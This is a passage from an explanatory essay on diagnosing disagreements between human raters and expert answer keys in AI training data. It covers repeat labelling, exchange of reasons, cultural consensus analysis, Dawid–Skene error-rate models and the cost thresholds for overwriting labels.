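The order of the checks matters because each makes the next easier to interpret. If a rater gives the same label twice and then changes it after reading the experts' reasons, those reasons probably caused the change. A rater who had labeled the item only once might have changed the label anyway.

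### Was the question clear?

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish unclear instructions from items that don't contain enough information to answer the question. Developers can fix the instruction "choose the better reply" by defining "better". But no definition will help a psychiatrist work out whether an anonymous user is a lonely adult or a teenager in crisis, so developers have to add the missing information or drop the item.

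Punishing the rater solves neither problem. Harvey and colleagues cite research finding that managers of labelling projects often treated low agreement as the raters' fault, rejected their work and refused to pay for it. If many raters disagree about the same items, the task is a more likely cause than the raters.

Raters may not realise that they are answering different questions. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examined the reasons annotators gave when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators often gave different labels because they were judging different parts of what the sentence conveyed. Developers could catch some of these cases by asking the rater and an expert to write down how they understood the question before either sees the other's label.

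### Does the rater repeat the label?

In a blind repeat, the rater judges the item again without seeing the earlier label. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a sensible way to do this in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. The researchers waited a long time before repeating a pair, reversed the order of the responses, and included some identical pairs to catch inattentive raters. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but someone choosing at random on a five-point scale would come that close 52% of the time.

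Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found more inconsistency. They asked crowdworkers to label 50 items for each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and to label them again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated 74.2% of their labels, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. By the subtraction Saravanan and colleagues proposed, only about 7.5 of the 33.3 percentage points of disagreement between people came from stable differences. Abercrombie's team had chosen items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so labels for ordinary items may be more consistent.

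Repeating a question once also misses half of the random labels, because a rater who picks between two answers at random will pick the same one again half the time. Three repeats would expose seven-eighths of them, but *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating questions takes time and money and can make raters careless. Its alternative relies on transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

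Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that asking raters to label the same items again would distinguish matters of opinion from unclear items, since people might give the same answer on a matter of opinion but change it on an ambiguous item. To test this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The categories had no significant relation to how often raters agreed with each other or with themselves. The two researchers also had trouble agreeing on the classifications, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

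### Does the label survive an exchange of reasons?

Annotators in a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues rejected many of their own labels on a second look, and most large disagreements between Cooper's raters shrank after discussion. If a rater withdraws a label, it was probably an error, unless the rater was deferring to the experts. Developers can make deference less likely by hiding names and job titles and by letting the experts reconsider too.

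If the rater keeps the label, reviewers can examine the written reason. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether language models' replies suit Arab culture, researchers reviewed the 50 replies on which raters disagreed most. The researchers called a rating an error only if the rater's own explanation didn't support it. One such error involved a reply about the right age for a daughter to live with her boyfriend, which two raters scored 1 and a third scored 5.

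This rule catches slips, such as reading a scale upside down, without requiring raters to share the researchers' values. But it would miss a rater who recommends the screening test because they wrongly believe a positive result means a 90% chance of disease, since that belief does support the label. Reviewers therefore also need to check whether the rater's reason is true. If it is false, they need to ask whether the rater would change the label after being corrected, because the error may not have caused the divergence.

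*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators who gave the same kind of explanation were highly likely to choose the same label. A shared label is a less reliable sign of shared reasoning. In about 13% of the items in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, annotators chose the same label but understood the text differently. A rater can therefore agree with the experts for a bad reason, and developers who check only divergences will miss this.

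### Are the experts right?

Experts can disagree even when they use the same scale. In *ASA physical status classifications* (1978), 255 anaesthetists classified ten hypothetical patients on their profession's standard scale of health before surgery. On average, they rated only 5.9 of the patients consistently, and their answers varied widely for four patients. A rater who disagreed with one anaesthetist about any of those four might have agreed with another.

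Walter and Irwig (1988) warn in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that assuming a senior clinician is always right distorts the estimated error rates of everyone else. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a rater who never makes a mistake will appear to be wrong 10% of the time.

Developers can audit disputed items by asking other experts to work through them without seeing the key or the rater's label. They should include some items where a rater withdrew a label, in case that label was right.

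### Does one answer key fit the group?

Anthropologists often know neither the right answers to their questions nor which people know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) shows how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among people's answers. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this method, called cultural consensus theory, to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

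The model assumes that one key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person has the same chance of knowing every answer. That chance is the person's competence, D. People who don't know an answer guess. On a true-false question, two people always match if both know the answer and match half the time otherwise, so

P(match) = D₁ × D₂ + (1 − D₁ × D₂) / 2

Rearranging this gives their agreement after correction for guessing:

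2 × P(match) − 1 = D₁ × D₂

With three people, there are three such products and three unknown competences, which is enough to solve for each one. Romney and colleagues tested the method on a general knowledge quiz with 40 questions. Call three of the students Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann and Ben matched on 27 questions, Ann and Cal on 25, and Ben and Cal on 34, so their corrected agreements were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. Ann's competence is then

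√(0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70) ≈ 0.35

which is also her real score after correction for guessing. The same calculation gives 0.99 for Ben and 0.71 for Cal, although both really scored 0.80. Using more people makes the estimates better. With all 41 students, the estimated competences had a correlation of 0.93 with the real scores, and the recovered key was right on 39 of the 40 questions.

The model also includes a test of whether a single answer key fits. If it does, one list of competences should reproduce nearly all of the corrected agreements between pairs of people. Researchers put these agreements in a table and calculate its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern one list of scores explains. One eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, and the competences on its list should all be positive. For the quiz, the largest was 13.95 and the next was 2.71.

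In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. One answer key explained 69% of the variation in their agreement and a second explained 8%, which supports using a single key. When 23 people judged which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of them had negative competence scores. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople shared no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies. A similar result for raters judging arguments would be a reason not to mark them all against one key.

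But a good fit doesn't show that the key is true. Most of the students believed that Burton was the star of *Spartacus*, so the recovered key had the wrong answer to that question, and anyone who knew it was Kirk Douglas would seem mistaken. In Guatemala, the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Polio spreads from person to person, but 17 of the 24 people called it non-contagious, so the key almost certainly listed it that way too. Romney and colleagues wanted to know what the townspeople believed, so such errors don't count against their method, but they would matter a great deal to a developer who used the key to train a medical chatbot.

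### Estimating each rater's error rates

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often each person makes each kind of mistake when the right answers are unknown. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each person departs from them. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to people who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) released software for this and related models.

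Walter and Irwig illustrate this type of model with three readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The readers looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs, and the model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it.

| | Estimated rate of false alarms | Estimated rate of missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| Reader 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% |
| Reader 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% |

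This calculation needs at least three readers. Three readers' verdicts on a man can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent figures. The model also has seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each reader and the proportion of men with thickening.

For 59 of the men, only reader 2 saw thickening. With the rates in the table, Bayes's rule gives a 6% chance that reader 2 was right about any one of these men. A developer who trusted the model would therefore overrule reader 2.

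Walter and Irwig point out that reader 2 may be less accurate or may be using different criteria, and that readers 1 and 3 may be making the same mistakes. The model assumes that readers' errors are independent, so a mistake shared by readers 1 and 3 would count as evidence against reader 2. An expert outnumbered by novices who share a misconception would look unreliable for the same reason.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, object that models of this kind treat any departure from the consensus as an error. They simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that sometimes held different views. As the share of divisive items rose, models with a single answer key became worse at recovering the minority's answers. Their own model estimates a separate key for each group. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58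 for a similar model with one key.

Their model needs each rater's group as an input, and it treats a group's settled answer as correct for that group, so it would preserve a mistake that the whole group shares. All of these methods measure how well people's answers match a shared answer key, so developers can use them to choose which labels to investigate, but not to decide who is right.

### A hundred divergences

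Suppose developers put 100 divergent labels through the five checks and get the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Labels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt was unclear | 20 | Rewrite the prompt and collect new labels from both rater and experts |
| The rater didn't repeat the label | 12 | Leave the label out, and let raters abstain |
| The rater withdrew it after reading the experts' reasons | 28 | Use the revised label, and audit a sample |
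| The rater kept it, but it rests on a false claim or bad inference | 15 | Correct it, explain why, and check the rater's similar labels |
| The experts' key was wrong | 5 | Correct the key and mark everyone's answers again |
| The rater gives the considerations a different weight | 20 | Depends on the view of reasoning |

A developer who calls all 100 labels rater errors is wrong about at least 45: the 20 with an unclear prompt, the 5 with a wrong key and the 20 with a different weighting. The developer could be wrong about as many as 57, because a label that a rater doesn't repeat may be a non-attitude rather than a slip. Calling all 100 preferences would be wrong for 80 of them.

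Stopping early is also risky. Preferences make up 25% of the labels that remain after developers set aside the unclear prompts, and 29% after the blind repeat. Even among the 40 labels that raters keep after reading the experts' reasons, only half are preferences. Developers who treated all 40 as a minority's values would train on 15 mistakes and describe five correct answers as matters of taste.

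### The last twenty labels

How to treat the 20 labels where the rater weighs considerations differently from the experts depends on which of the three views of reasoning one holds. In a typical case, the rater and the experts agree that a positive screening result means a 9% chance of disease, but the rater cares more about early warning.

People who think reasoning has right answers would follow the experts, because they believe someone can be wrong about how much a consideration should count. That is reasonable if experts can detect the right weight. But the arithmetic behind the 9% doesn't determine the weight, so developers would need other evidence that the experts' weighting is better.

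Permissivists would keep both labels unless someone could show that one of the weightings was unreasonable. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Keeping both labels preserves the rater's view, but a chatbot still has to answer the user. It could explain how the recommendation depends on how much the user minds false alarms.

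People who think answers are right or wrong only by a stated standard would look at what the task asked for. If the instructions specified a weight and the rater used another, the rater misapplied them. If the instructions didn't specify one, neither side is at fault, and the developers should choose a weight or ask openly for preferences. This is the most practical of the three treatments, though someone still has to defend the weight the developers choose.

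### Costs and the burden of proof

Developers will sometimes have to act before they know why a rater disagreed. They can then compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the rater's label is an error, E the cost of training on an error, and V the cost of overwriting a sound label. Overwriting has the lower expected cost when

p > V / (E + V)

The costs in the table are invented.

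| Disputed judgment | E | V | Overwrite if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a step in a proof is valid | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Whether a reply to a grieving user is too blunt | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The rater calls a counselling reply safe, but experts think it ignores a suicide threat | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| The rater thinks a counselling reply ignores a suicide threat, but experts call it safe | 2 | 20 | 91% |

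When people check a proof, wrongly siding with the rater and wrongly siding with the experts do about equal harm, because both leave a false label in the data. Developers should therefore go with whoever is more likely to be right. With the earlier figures of 98% accuracy for the key and 80% for the rater, and independent mistakes, the rater is wrong in about 92% of their disagreements over a yes-or-no question. The burden of proof is therefore on the rater, but once the rater names the line where the experts went wrong, the experts have to defend it. Checking a single line is usually easy, so developers seldom need to rely on probabilities.

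Many counselling judgments concern tone or emphasis. In these cases, anyone who wants to overwrite a rater's label should have to identify a false claim or a stated rule that the rater broke. One rater's unusual taste does little damage, but removing every label that departs from the experts' style could produce a chatbot that suits only some users.

Danger changes who should bear the burden of proof. Approving a reply that ignores a suicide threat could lead to a death, so whoever says the reply is safe should have to justify that, whether that person is the rater or an expert. Unnecessary caution also does harm, since it may drive users away, but usually less. When the probability is close to the threshold, developers can leave the label out of training until someone has looked at it again, which means training without one example.
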